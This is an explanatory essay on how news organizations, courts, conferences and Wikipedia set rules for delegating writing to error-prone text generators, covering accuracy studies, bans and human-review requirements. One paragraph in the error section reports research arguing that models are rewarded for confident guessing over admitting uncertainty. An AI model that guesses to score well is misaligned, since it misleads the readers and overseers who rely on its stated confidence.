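# How organizations decide which tasks to delegate to unreliable text generators

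## What organizations hand to text generators, and how the output goes wrong

A text generator is an AI system that writes text in response to a request. It is usually a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Newsrooms, courts, law firms and other professional bodies use text generators for parts of their written work. The text is fluent but sometimes wrong, so many of these bodies have published rules on which tasks their staff may delegate and what a person must do with the result. Delegation here means giving a text generator a task, or one step of it, whether or not a person checks the result.

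### The steps of a writing task

An organization can delegate any step in producing a news report or a legal brief and keep the others. To report on a council meeting, for example, a reporter finds the recording, the agenda and earlier coverage, transcribes the recording, translates anything in another language, summarizes the long documents and writes a draft. Editors then revise the draft, check names, figures and quotes against the sources, approve it and publish it. A legal brief goes through similar steps, but its sources include case law and the last step is filing it with a court.

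Newsrooms delegate transcription and translation far more than anything else. *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026 for the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Of these newsrooms, 78% used AI in some way for transcription and translation. For most other work, including copyediting, verification, image creation and story planning, the share was between 21% and 40%. Only 10% let a system carry out transcription and translation alone, and 4% or fewer did so for any other step. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* built a tool that transcribes videos of public meetings, and its reporters use the transcripts to follow more towns and school districts than they could attend.

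Lambertini and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because readers see a mistake in a draft or an image and blame the journalist, whereas a transcript stays inside the newsroom. That is plausible, but the editors and executives surveyed mostly gave other reasons for not using AI more widely: missing skills (61%), cultural resistance (52%) and unclear uses (45%). Some 27% cited a lack of clear ethical or editorial guidelines.

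Newsroom projects also fit this pattern of small, early steps. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who reviewed 725 AI projects at news outlets in 80 countries, reports in *Why your AI survival plan should start with a smile* (2026) that most automate a single repetitive action or assist a person. But some outlets use AI to draft articles. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which found that AI wrote part or all of about 9% of new articles. The newspapers rarely disclosed this, and the practice was most common at small local papers.

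### Why fluent text can be wrong

A language model learns from a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it writes by predicting one word after another. The likely words are often true because much of the training text is accurate, but prediction doesn't include checking the sentence against the facts. When the training text contains little relevant information, the model still produces a sentence that sounds right.

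OpenAI researchers argued in a 2025 paper that developers have also unintentionally rewarded guessing, because the usual training and tests give a model credit for a lucky guess and nothing for admitting uncertainty. The models that score best are therefore the ones that guess. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of AI answers to news questions by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, quotes the paper, and the study's own data fit the argument. The systems declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round.

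Most current chatbots search the web before they answer, so their errors often start with the search. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 wrong answers to news questions by cause. In 39%, the system had found no adequate source, and in 33% it had found a source on the same topic with different details. For example, when asked in Hindi about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, systems answered 10–12%, based on English-language pages, but the BBC Hindi article used to write the question gave 7%. Only about 3% of the errors came from misreading the correct source.

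Four kinds of error recur in professional work, and the broadcasters' study has examples of all of them.

- Fabrication is output that states something with no basis; many people call it hallucination. Perplexity, asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, supplied a quote from a city council spokesperson that the BBC could not find anywhere.
- Misattribution credits real material to the wrong person or source. ChatGPT put a minister's description of the Ukraine minerals deal into the mouth of President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister.
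- Omission leaves out something the reader needs. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, and did not add that researchers had investigated only 29 of the 219.
- An outdated fact was once true. In late May 2025 Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death.

Some of these errors are easier to spot than others. Anyone who searches for an invented quote will fail to find it. Both numbers in the climate sentence check out, and only a reader who goes back to the source will learn that the true proportion was 25 out of 29.

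### How accurate the systems are

In that same study, the EBU and the BBC brought together 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinions added by the system. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, which is the figure news organizations cite most often. Including answers given the milder grade of "some issues", 81% had a problem.

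The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing as well as answers with false statements. Poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, affected 31% of answers, and significant inaccuracy affected 20%. Gemini also raised the total, because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems, compared with no more than 24% for any other system.

Accuracy was already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, even though the BBC had used paid versions of some of the systems in the first round and free ones in the second. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, publications such as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) were still citing the October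 2025 figures, which describe systems that the developers have since replaced.

In 2026 tests, chatbots did much better on plain factual questions. Over two weeks in February, Suzgun and colleagues gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC articles published the same day, in six languages. The average score was 88%, and the best system, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. On a similar test, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and a little over 80% in 2024.

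Multiple-choice tests overstate the systems' accuracy, since the right answer is always among the options. When Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions in both formats, accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 70% without them. Scores also dropped to between 19% and 70% when the researchers added a false detail to the question, the kind of mistake a hurried reporter or a junior lawyer might make.

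Professional writing rarely consists of single answers, so the number of errors in a longer text matters more than whether one answer is correct. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on 3,135 prompts about political news. The systems were the versions current on May 10, 2026, and had web search available. Software split each answer into checkable claims, and an AI judge labeled each claim true or false.

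| System | Answers with at least one false claim | Claims per answer | Average share of an answer's claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

A low error rate per claim turns into a high error rate per answer because each answer contains many claims. If 17 claims each had an independent 4.3% chance of being false, about 53% of answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.957¹⁷). The measured 41% for Claude Opus 4.7 is lower, which suggests false claims cluster in some answers.

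These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the judge sometimes marked claims as false when human experts accepted them. The experts agreed only moderately on which claims were false. The ranking may also be biased, because the judge ran on two OpenAI models, one of which was GPT-5.5, the system that came out best. Even so, there was a fivefold gap between systems released within months of one another, so an organization needs the figure for the system it uses, not a general figure for "AI accuracy".

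Tests on contested and fast-changing subjects give mixed results. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, in which chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims circulating online and got misinformation from them, even after it had published corrections. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test that put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated facts and left out caveats, such as when a rule applied to only one part of the United Kingdom.

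Outside news, the evidence is thinner and less encouraging. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers one narrow professional task, naming the software packages (bundles of reusable code) that a program needs. Five recent models made up 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, compared with 3.6% for the best model in a 2024 test. In medicine, Suzgun and colleagues cite 2025 research in which 30–50% of individual statements in AI answers may have lacked adequate support from their sources.

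### Terms for deciding what to delegate

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether an output is right, compared with doing the task by hand. A programmer can catch an invented package name in seconds by looking it up in a public registry. A summary of a 300-page report is much harder to verify, because only someone who knows the report can tell what the summary leaves out.

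Stakes are the harm an error would cause if nobody caught it, including who would bear that harm and whether anyone could undo it. A poor headline suggestion briefly irritates an editor, while an invented precedent in a court filing can harm a client who never knew that the lawyer had used a text generator.

The error rate is the share of outputs with at least one error that matters for the task, and the catch rate is the share of those errors that a check finds. An escaped error is one that passes the check and reaches a reader, client or court. Suppose a text generator writes 1,000 summaries, 90 of them contain one error each, and an editor finds 72 of the errors. The error rate is 9%, the catch rate is 80%, and 18 errors escape. In general, where each faulty output has one error:

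escaped errors per output = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

An organization can reduce the number of errors that get past review by improving either the tool or the check, but a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. If the tool makes half as many errors but the editor, now more trusting, catches only 60% of them instead of 80%, the same number get through.

In full review, a person checks every output before anyone uses it. In sampled checking, a person checks a random share and estimates the error rate of the rest. An editor who reads a random 100 of 5,000 transcripts and finds four bad ones can estimate that about 200 are bad in total, but will not know which of the unread ones are bad.

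Published rules on delegation fall into four groups. Some reserve certain tasks for people, however accurate the tool becomes. Others permit delegation but require a person to check every output before use. A third group adjusts the amount of checking for each task, based on how easily a person can verify the output and how serious an error would be. The most permissive require less checking once a tool has performed well enough in testing.

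## Rules that reserve tasks for people however accurate the tool

A category ban reserves a whole class of task for people. A newspaper that bans AI-drafted editorials turns one down even if every fact in it is right. One practical argument for bans is that they spare editors from checking generated articles, in which they might miss a fabrication. A ban is also easy to follow. A reporter on deadline can more easily remember not to draft with AI than work out how much checking a particular summary needs.

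The strongest case for bans is that some documents are valuable because of who produced them. People read an opinion piece to learn what its author thinks, and a scientist who submits a paper for review wants another scientist's judgment. If a text generator supplies the opinion or the judgment, readers don't get what they wanted, however accurate the text is. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Policy* is based on this view. The science policy magazine's editors ask contributors not to generate copy because they believe conversations about policy "can only be had among humans".

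### What newsrooms forbid

Most newsrooms with AI policies ban generated writing and images, according to *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). But they differ on which steps they reserve for people. The standards editors of Axios and Bloomberg News described their rules to CJR in July 2026. MIT Technology Review sets out its rule in its *Editorial guidelines*, and the news site Coda does so in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

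| Outlet | What staff may not do with AI | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Create any text | Make some data visualizations; get suggestions for headlines and image descriptions |
| MIT Technology Review | Draft articles or parts of articles | Generate ideas, do research, transcribe interviews, draft headlines and social media posts |
| Bloomberg News | Write or edit a story from scratch | Analyze large datasets, speed up research, automate routine tasks |
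| Coda | Publish AI text as the finished article; generate quotes or reconstruct statements | Produce a rough draft, transcribe, translate, draft newsletter copy |

Suppose a reporter gives a text generator her notes, gets back five paragraphs and rewrites every sentence. Axios and MIT Technology Review would forbid this, because the text generator wrote the draft. Coda would allow it, since it lets journalists use AI text as "a scaffold, a rough draft, a starting point". But Coda also requires a journalist to write all the journalism it publishes, and doesn't specify how much the reporter must rewrite to count as the writer. Whether Bloomberg News would allow it depends on whether a draft made from her notes counts as "from scratch".

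In April 2026, after publishing quotes that AI had invented, the technology site Ars Technica barred its staff from using AI to produce or extract anything it attributes to a named source. The ban on extraction is unusual, but extraction is also risky, because a text generator asked to pull a quote from a transcript writes it out again word by word and can change it. Coda addresses the same risk by allowing reporters to use AI transcripts but requiring them to compare every published quote with the recording.

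The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bans AI for drafting and editing, including the grammar tool Grammarly, and treats undisclosed AI text in a draft as plagiarism. Other bans are explicitly provisional. Eileen O'Reilly, head of standards at Axios, told CJR that its ban on generated text was the policy "right now" and promised to be open about any change. Axios had already loosened an older rule against AI-written stories in July 2025, according to Semafor's *Fortune and Axios warm to AI*.

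### The dispute over AI-written opinion pieces

On August 24, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticized the US Treasury's interventions in the bond market. Readers ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, and one test labeled all of it AI. The next day Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI, in an interview with NOTUS for *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," he said, adding that he didn't see why anyone cared and comparing his use of AI to using a calculator.

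The paper stood by Druckenmiller. Paul Gigot, who edits its opinion pages, said the test for outside contributors was whether the argument was their own and whether they had the standing to make it. His staff work under a stricter rule. In a column that Roush (2026) quoted at length in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Gigot wrote that they may not let AI draft a column or editorial, because readers need to know that the staff aren't subcontracting their ideas or prose. He argued that outside contributors aren't professional writers, and that many politicians and chief executives already use speechwriters. He suspected that Druckenmiller had had human help with earlier pieces.

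Gigot's argument is consistent if people read a columnist for the writing and an investor for his views on bonds. But it depends on the views staying the investor's own when a text generator writes them up. Requarth (2026) doubts this in *Feels like thinking*, arguing that writers who use AI may not be able to tell whether an idea is theirs. Druckenmiller had decades of experience and a settled opinion, so this worry seems to apply less to him than to someone who starts with only a topic.

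The comparison with ghostwriters also weakens Gigot's argument. In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, the journalist Dan Kennedy (2026) wants either original writing or full openness about who wrote a piece, whether the ghostwriter is a human or an AI. LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some of the *Journal*'s reporters and their union were also uneasy about the precedent.

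Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would do the same as Gigot, and none of those who replied said yes. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, an AI-drafted summary edited by Abu-Fadel (2026), describes their answers. The *Los Angeles Times* lets outside writers use AI for research but not for text. *USA Today* allows only basic spelling and grammar checks. The *Chicago Tribune* wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans". The summary doesn't give the number who replied, and editors with a clear ban could answer more easily than those without a policy.

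The *Financial Times* had enforced a ban earlier that month. The Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann had used AI to condense his own longer draft of a column, and the newspaper added a note saying that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. In *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, Tofel (2026) asks whether that rule makes sense, given that Microsoft Word has long suggested changes to people's sentences. He has a point, because if the rule is meant to ensure that columns present the author's own argument, Hausmann's longer draft is good evidence that his did.

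AI text was already on opinion pages before the dispute. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the audit behind the 9% figure for AI-written news, also covered 45,000 opinion pieces in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The opinion pieces were 6.4 times more likely to contain AI text than news articles in the same papers. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that in the month before the Druckenmiller debate, Pangram labeled only 10 of 310 guest pieces at three publications as at least 80% AI, and another 40 as partly AI.

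### Bans in peer review and on Wikipedia

In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, banned the researchers who peer-review its grant applications from using AI to analyze the applications or write critiques. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) gives confidentiality as the reason. To get a useful critique, a reviewer has to give the tool detailed information about an unpublished application, and nobody can guarantee where that information goes. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reminded applicants that the ban still applied.

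The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in AI research, designed its 2026 reviewing rules mostly to keep judgment with people. Authors could require reviewers who used no AI, or accept reviewers who used it in limited ways. Reviewers in the permissive group could ask a text generator to explain the paper's mathematics, find related work and polish the finished review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or even outline the review. The organizers write in ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* that their top priority is for people, not language models, to evaluate the papers and compose the reviews.

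English Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bars editors from using AI to generate or rewrite any article text. They may use it to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate guidance, and to improve their own writing if it adds no content. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that volunteers adopted the ban on March 20, 2026, when AI-related complaints were overwhelming editors. An earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* puts the vote at 40 to 2 and reports that a later wording narrowed the exception for editors' own writing to "basic copyedits".

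### Which bans would survive a tool that made no errors

Organizations often give several reasons for a ban at once. *Why we do not use generative AI in STPP* (2025), from a policy program at the University of Michigan, lists accuracy, trust, costs, copyright and learning. A text generator that never made a mistake would resolve only the concern about accuracy, so whether a ban would outlast such a tool depends on which reason mainly motivates it.

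If text generators made no errors, Ars Technica's ban on using them to extract quotes would lose its purpose, because they would be as reliable as copy and paste. Wikipedia's ban would lose the reason given in its guideline, that AI text often breaks the site's core content policies, because a perfect tool could write articles that are objective, rest on reliable sources and contain no original research. But some editors have another reason to keep the ban, which would apply even to a perfect tool. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Barkeep49, an influential editor, as saying that it matters to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans".

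The argument from authorship is strongest where a text expresses somebody's judgment. It would still justify ICML's rule and a ban on opinion pieces whose argument came from a text generator. It is weaker for routine news reports, which readers mostly want to be true and complete, though some journalists disagree. One who uses AI for other work told CJR that they refuse to write with it, however formulaic the story, because readers of earnings and sports reports deserve to hear the news from people who understand why readers need it.

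Concern for readers' trust is a clearer reason to disclose AI use than to ban it. In a 2025 University of Minnesota survey cited in OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom*, 52% of 1,128 people said it was very important that newsrooms disclose AI use in writing articles, even when humans had verified the information. Their concern therefore goes beyond errors, but they asked for a label. Martin Schori, who used to run AI projects at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, told CJR that its chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions without a single email about it. He thinks readers mainly want to know whether a person makes the bigger decisions. The lack of emails is weak evidence of trust, however, and a chatbot that readers choose to use differs from an article under a reporter's name.

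A ban meant to protect the writer's own thinking has to cover more than drafting. ICML comes closest to such a ban, because its suggested workflow has reviewers write down a paper's strengths, weaknesses and overall judgment outside the AI tool. MIT Technology Review bans AI drafts but encourages staff to use AI to generate ideas, so its rule protects their writing more than their thinking. The Stanford Daily bans using AI to shape ideas as well as to write.

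Coda stresses preserving its staff's skills above its other reasons. Its editors fear "gradual drift", in which staff rely more and more on AI drafts and summaries and lose the instincts their journalism needs. Gigot likewise wants younger writers to learn to write for themselves. Neither offers evidence that skills have declined, and Coda still permits rough AI drafts despite its concern. Even a perfect tool wouldn't remove that concern and would probably increase it, since staff would have fewer reasons to write anything themselves.

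Some rules protect confidentiality. A tool that never made mistakes could still leak a grant application or a source's name, so perfect accuracy would not remove the reason for NIH's ban. That reason might not apply to a tool that runs on the reviewer's own computer and sends nothing out. ICML already lets its permissive group give papers to tools that limit data retention and don't train on what users enter. Coda keeps anything that could identify a source out of external AI systems.

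### Objections to bans

Bans are hard to enforce. The *Denver Post* screens letters and columns with an AI detector, but its opinion editor is certain the paper has unknowingly published AI text. *The New York Times* bans contributors from using AI, and Spiers writes in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that her contract there forbids it for "any aspect" of writing columns. In late November 2026 the *Times* ran an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, and the AI detector Pangram estimated that AI had written over 70% of it. Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, got the same result and found higher figures for several of Alpert's other articles. Alpert denied using AI for any of them. According to him, editors took the essay through several rounds of revision, so either they missed the AI text or the detector was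 wrong.

Pangram's makers say their AI-text detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of human-written texts, though some users complain of false positives. At the makers' rate, a newspaper that screened 10,000 human-written articles would wrongly accuse about one author. But a low average error rate doesn't show whether the detector is right about a particular writer who disputes its result. Wikipedia's guideline addresses this problem by requiring evidence beyond writing style before anyone punishes an editor, since some people write like language models.

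Some people break a rule against using AI even when they have accepted it voluntarily. ICML assigned its no-AI policy only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they didn't mind, yet 506 of them used AI, in 795 reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the detection method as easy to get around and likely to catch only careless use, such as pasting a generated review without changes, so the true number was probably higher. Still, because the reviewers had agreed to the rule, the organizers were able to delete the reviews and reject 497 papers connected to the offenders without having to argue that any of the reviews was bad.

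A ban may also lead people to hide their AI use, and an editor who doesn't know that AI wrote a passage won't look for the errors AI tends to make. In the newspaper audit, a manual check of 100 flagged articles found only five disclosures. But few of the newspapers had public policies, so bans can't explain most of the missing disclosures. A newsroom can reduce the incentive to hide AI use by permitting some uses. Coda asks staff to note in the editorial record when AI played a material part in an article, but doesn't make them log every use.

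The last objection is that bans give up real gains. For most newsrooms the loss is modest so far, because a ban on drafting still lets them use AI for transcription and translation, the tasks they delegate most. O'Reilly hopes Axios can use AI to transcribe and summarize council and school board meetings that nobody covers now, with reporters following up and writing the stories. The loss is greater for a small paper that has too few reporters to write them and may have to choose between an AI-written article and none. Accuracy is a good reason for such a paper to hesitate today, though that reason will weaken as the tools improve. The audit found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain fabricated claims.

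Bans can also be unfair. Helen Jung, an opinion editor at *The Oregonian*, pointed out that newspapers publish pieces that communications staff write or heavily edit for executives and officials, so she would find it hard to forbid contributors without such staff from polishing their work with AI. She allows that kind of help but still refuses pieces in which AI generated the argument or the draft.

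## Rules that require a person to check everything

A newsroom could let staff use text generators for many tasks, as long as a responsible person reviews every output before readers see it. A ban on AI drafts would give up any time they might save. Under the review rule, a small paper with no reporter free to write up a council meeting could publish an AI-written account once someone on staff had compared it with the recording.

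The rule has practical advantages. Editors don't need to know the tool's error rate, which varies widely between systems and changes with new releases. They also don't need to prove that AI wrote a passage, as they would to enforce a ban, because whoever approves a text is responsible for it however it was written. Most organizations already have the people and habits the rule depends on, since editors read reporters' copy and lawyers sign what they file. An imperfect check is still useful, because an editor who misses one error in five stops the other four. Only experiments can show how many errors reviewers actually catch.

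### How the Associated Press changed its rules

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency that supplies stories to other outlets, so its customers can repeat its mistakes. It released its first guidance on generative AI on August 16, 2023 (Poynter, 2023). In *Standards around generative AI*, Amanda Barrett, AP's vice president for standards and inclusion, told staff to treat anything from a text generator as "unvetted source material", which may be worth following up but isn't enough to publish. Staff could experiment cautiously with ChatGPT but could not use it to create publishable content. Barrett told an AP reporter that the agency wanted to "do a little experimentation but also be safe" (Fortune, 2023).

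*AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* describes three trials, announced by AP in 2024, in which customers would receive edited AI text. AI would translate AP stories into Spanish, and AP's Spanish-language translation staff would edit the results. AI would also summarize finished stories and suggest headlines for some of them, and a journalist would review each summary and headline. AP promised to label the translations, because translating a story can change it considerably. Every trial started from stories AP journalists had written, so the person checking a summary could compare it with the original and notice what it left out.

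AP extended its list of permitted uses in 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), a short summary dated July 26, lists the uses now open to journalists, including early-stage research and document summaries. AP still requires a journalist to review all output. White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026), dated October 19, lists an AP announcement titled "AP updates newsroom standards for artificial intelligence", which may concern the same revision or a later one.

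| Task | August 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating stories for customers | Forbidden | Trial from English to Spanish, edited and labeled | Allowed with review |
| Writing story summaries and headlines | Forbidden | Trial, with a journalist editing | Allowed with review |
| Early-stage research | Cautious experiments; output is unvetted source material | No change announced | Allowed with review |
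| Original reporting, verification and editorial judgment | Journalists only | Journalists only | Journalists only |

AP now lets its customers read generated text, which it used to forbid, but journalists must still review the tool's output. Research is harder to review than a summary of AP's own story because there is no original to compare it with, so the journalist can't easily tell which sources the tool missed.

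The 2026 list doesn't include drafting whole news stories, though a duty to review wouldn't exclude it, since a reporter could check an AI draft line by line. AP's staff argued about AI drafting in early 2026, according to *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026). Aimee Rinehart, who manages AP's AI products, suggested that reporters could one day collect quotes at an event and have a language model write the story. She told colleagues that many editors would prefer an AI-written article to a human one, and one reporter called the attitude "insulting and abhorrent". AP said the exchange didn't reflect its overall position, but it has experimented with something close to drafting. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* describes an AP assistant that produces "write-throughs", or updated versions of developing stories.

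Fabrice Fries, chairman of the French news agency AFP, said in November 2026 that AI may assist the agency's journalism but may not generate content. AFP also requires human review. Fries told Chen (2026), in *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman*, that it is the journalist that "decides, that verifies, and that publishes". Even when software identifies a video as a deepfake, a journalist has to make the final judgment.

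### How widely newsrooms rely on review

Human review is probably the most common safeguard in newsrooms that have one. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries. Almost every newsroom she spoke to still regarded human oversight as its main protection. The interviewees were not a representative sample, and Sharma also found newsrooms where journalists use ChatGPT without a formal policy. Few newsrooms in the survey by Lambertini and colleagues let a system transcribe and translate alone, which fits a general reliance on people, but a newsroom can keep a person involved without having them check every line.

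A February 2026 briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI (2026)) reviewed three peer-reviewed papers that together cover 97 newsroom policies from 22 countries, the European Union and Latin America. The policies deal more with what AI tools produce than with the tools themselves, and they rarely give practical guidance on using products from outside companies. An editor may therefore be required to check a translation but have no advice on which errors the tool tends to make.

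### A filing rule in Florida and an exemption in the EU

Anyone who signs a filing in a Florida court must now vouch that the legal authorities in it, such as court decisions and statutes, "exist and are accurately cited". In a decision of May 28, 2026, *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, the Florida Supreme Court added this duty. Lawyers already had to certify that they accepted responsibility for what they signed, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026). The new duty also covers people without a lawyer, and the amendment expressly allows courts to punish a breach with penalties that include costs, striking the document and dismissing the case.

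The NY Daily Record (2026) reports that Florida's amendment took effect on June 15, 2026, and that New York has also amended its rules to deal with AI. Because the Florida court hadn't published the text in advance, it accepted comments from May 28 until August 11. Local courts in the state had been imposing different requirements to disclose AI use or certify filings. In a follow-up order, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) wrote that a uniform approach would better balance the courts' needs with those of the people who use them.

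Florida's rule avoids the enforcement problem that weakens bans. A judge who finds an invented case doesn't have to determine whether AI invented it, because the signer's promise is false either way. Lawyers may still use AI and don't have to disclose it, as Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) points out. The rule also shifts the work of finding invented citations away from court staff. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) suggests that the burden on staff was one reason the court acted.

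But the new promise covers only part of a filing. It takes little time to check whether a case exists, but longer to check whether it supports the lawyer's claim. The UNC librarian calls misstatements of real cases the "trickier" kind of error. It isn't clear that a correct citation to a misdescribed case would count as inaccurately cited. The signer's general responsibility for the document still applies to the rest of the filing.

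The EU's AI Act encourages review without requiring it. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required organizations to say so when they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper must therefore label an AI-written election report unless an editor reviews it before publication and the newspaper takes responsibility for it.

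The exemption doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who leads responsible AI at Czech Television and helped draft the EU's code of practice on AI transparency, is sceptical of how it will work. She told the Reuters Institute that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets" and to end up with an almost finished article. Some readers may also object to the exemption itself, since about half the respondents in the Minnesota survey strongly favored disclosure even for human-verified text.

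### Whether answering for a text means checking it

Behind these rules is an argument about accountability:

1. Someone must answer for a text that an organization publishes or files.
2. A text generator cannot answer for it, so a person must.
3. Therefore a person must check the text before it goes out.

Few people dispute that someone must be responsible for a text. A reader who finds a mistake needs someone to correct it, and a client whose case fails needs someone to compensate them. In 2026, the Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, drafted a revision of its voluntary ethics code that makes journalists responsible for their work "regardless of tools and technologies used", according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

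A text generator can't take responsibility for a text, because it has no money to pay damages and no license to lose. Its developer has money but didn't choose to publish the article or file the brief, so responsibility falls to the organization or its staff. Under the EU exemption, either can be responsible, including a company. A company can pay damages but needs a person to read the draft, so the party responsible for a text needn't be the one that checks it.

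The conclusion therefore doesn't follow from the two premises. A food company is responsible for every jar it sells, although its inspectors open only a few, and a newspaper's publisher is responsible for articles they have never read. The argument needs a further premise, such as that nobody should be blamed for an error they had no chance to catch. This is persuasive when a particular person's name is on the text, as with a byline or a signature on a court filing, but less so when the organization takes the blame, because it can decide to accept some risk and pay for the consequences.

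One manager at a German public broadcaster came close to this second view. She was among 16 media professionals interviewed by Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*. She held management responsible for errors in AI text, since a broadcaster can't "put 15,000 people in place" to check it all, but she made an exception for employees who were negligent or ignored approval procedures. She also said she sometimes uses her own AI assistant at work because the approved tools don't meet all her needs, so under her own exception she could be held responsible for an error.

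Defenders of universal review can answer that blame prevents more errors when it falls on an individual than when it falls on a company. A reporter who will have to explain a false quote has a strong reason to look it up, while a company may accept occasional corrections as routine. Compensation also arrives after the harm, and some harm, such as a false accusation in a news story, is hard to undo. These are good reasons to want a check, but it works only if the reporter has the time and skill to find the error.

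### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had little control over it. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person shields the system and those who chose it from blame. If a publisher halves its editing staff, doubles its output with AI and still requires an editor to approve every article, the editor will take the blame for mistakes that the publisher made likely.

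In interviews by Yu and colleagues, a junior journalist at a state-affiliated news organization in China recalled a manager saying to ask AI when short of ideas and come back with a dozen questions. The journalist said that "with my pay and resources I can only verify so far", and could show only that every sentence had a source. That protects the writer in a dispute, but it doesn't show that the source is right or that the article is complete.

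Another interviewee, at a German public broadcaster, described a colleague who had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. The interviewee pitied her because she had been busy and stressed, but still thought the outcome was right, saying "we own our stories". Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people, too few to show how common such situations are. In addition, most of the interviewees who held an author or editor responsible for AI errors were responding to hypothetical cases.

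In October 2026, union members at the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the *Kent Ravenna Record-Courier* in Ohio withheld their bylines for 14 days over DeeperDive, an AI chatbot that the papers' owner, USA TODAY Co., was adding to their websites. They demanded that the company remove their names from stories featuring the chatbot, according to Editor & Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns*, which carried the union's press release. Tawney Beans, who chairs the union's unit in Akron, said the chatbot's summaries fell short of the reporters' standards and of those the company "claims to follow".

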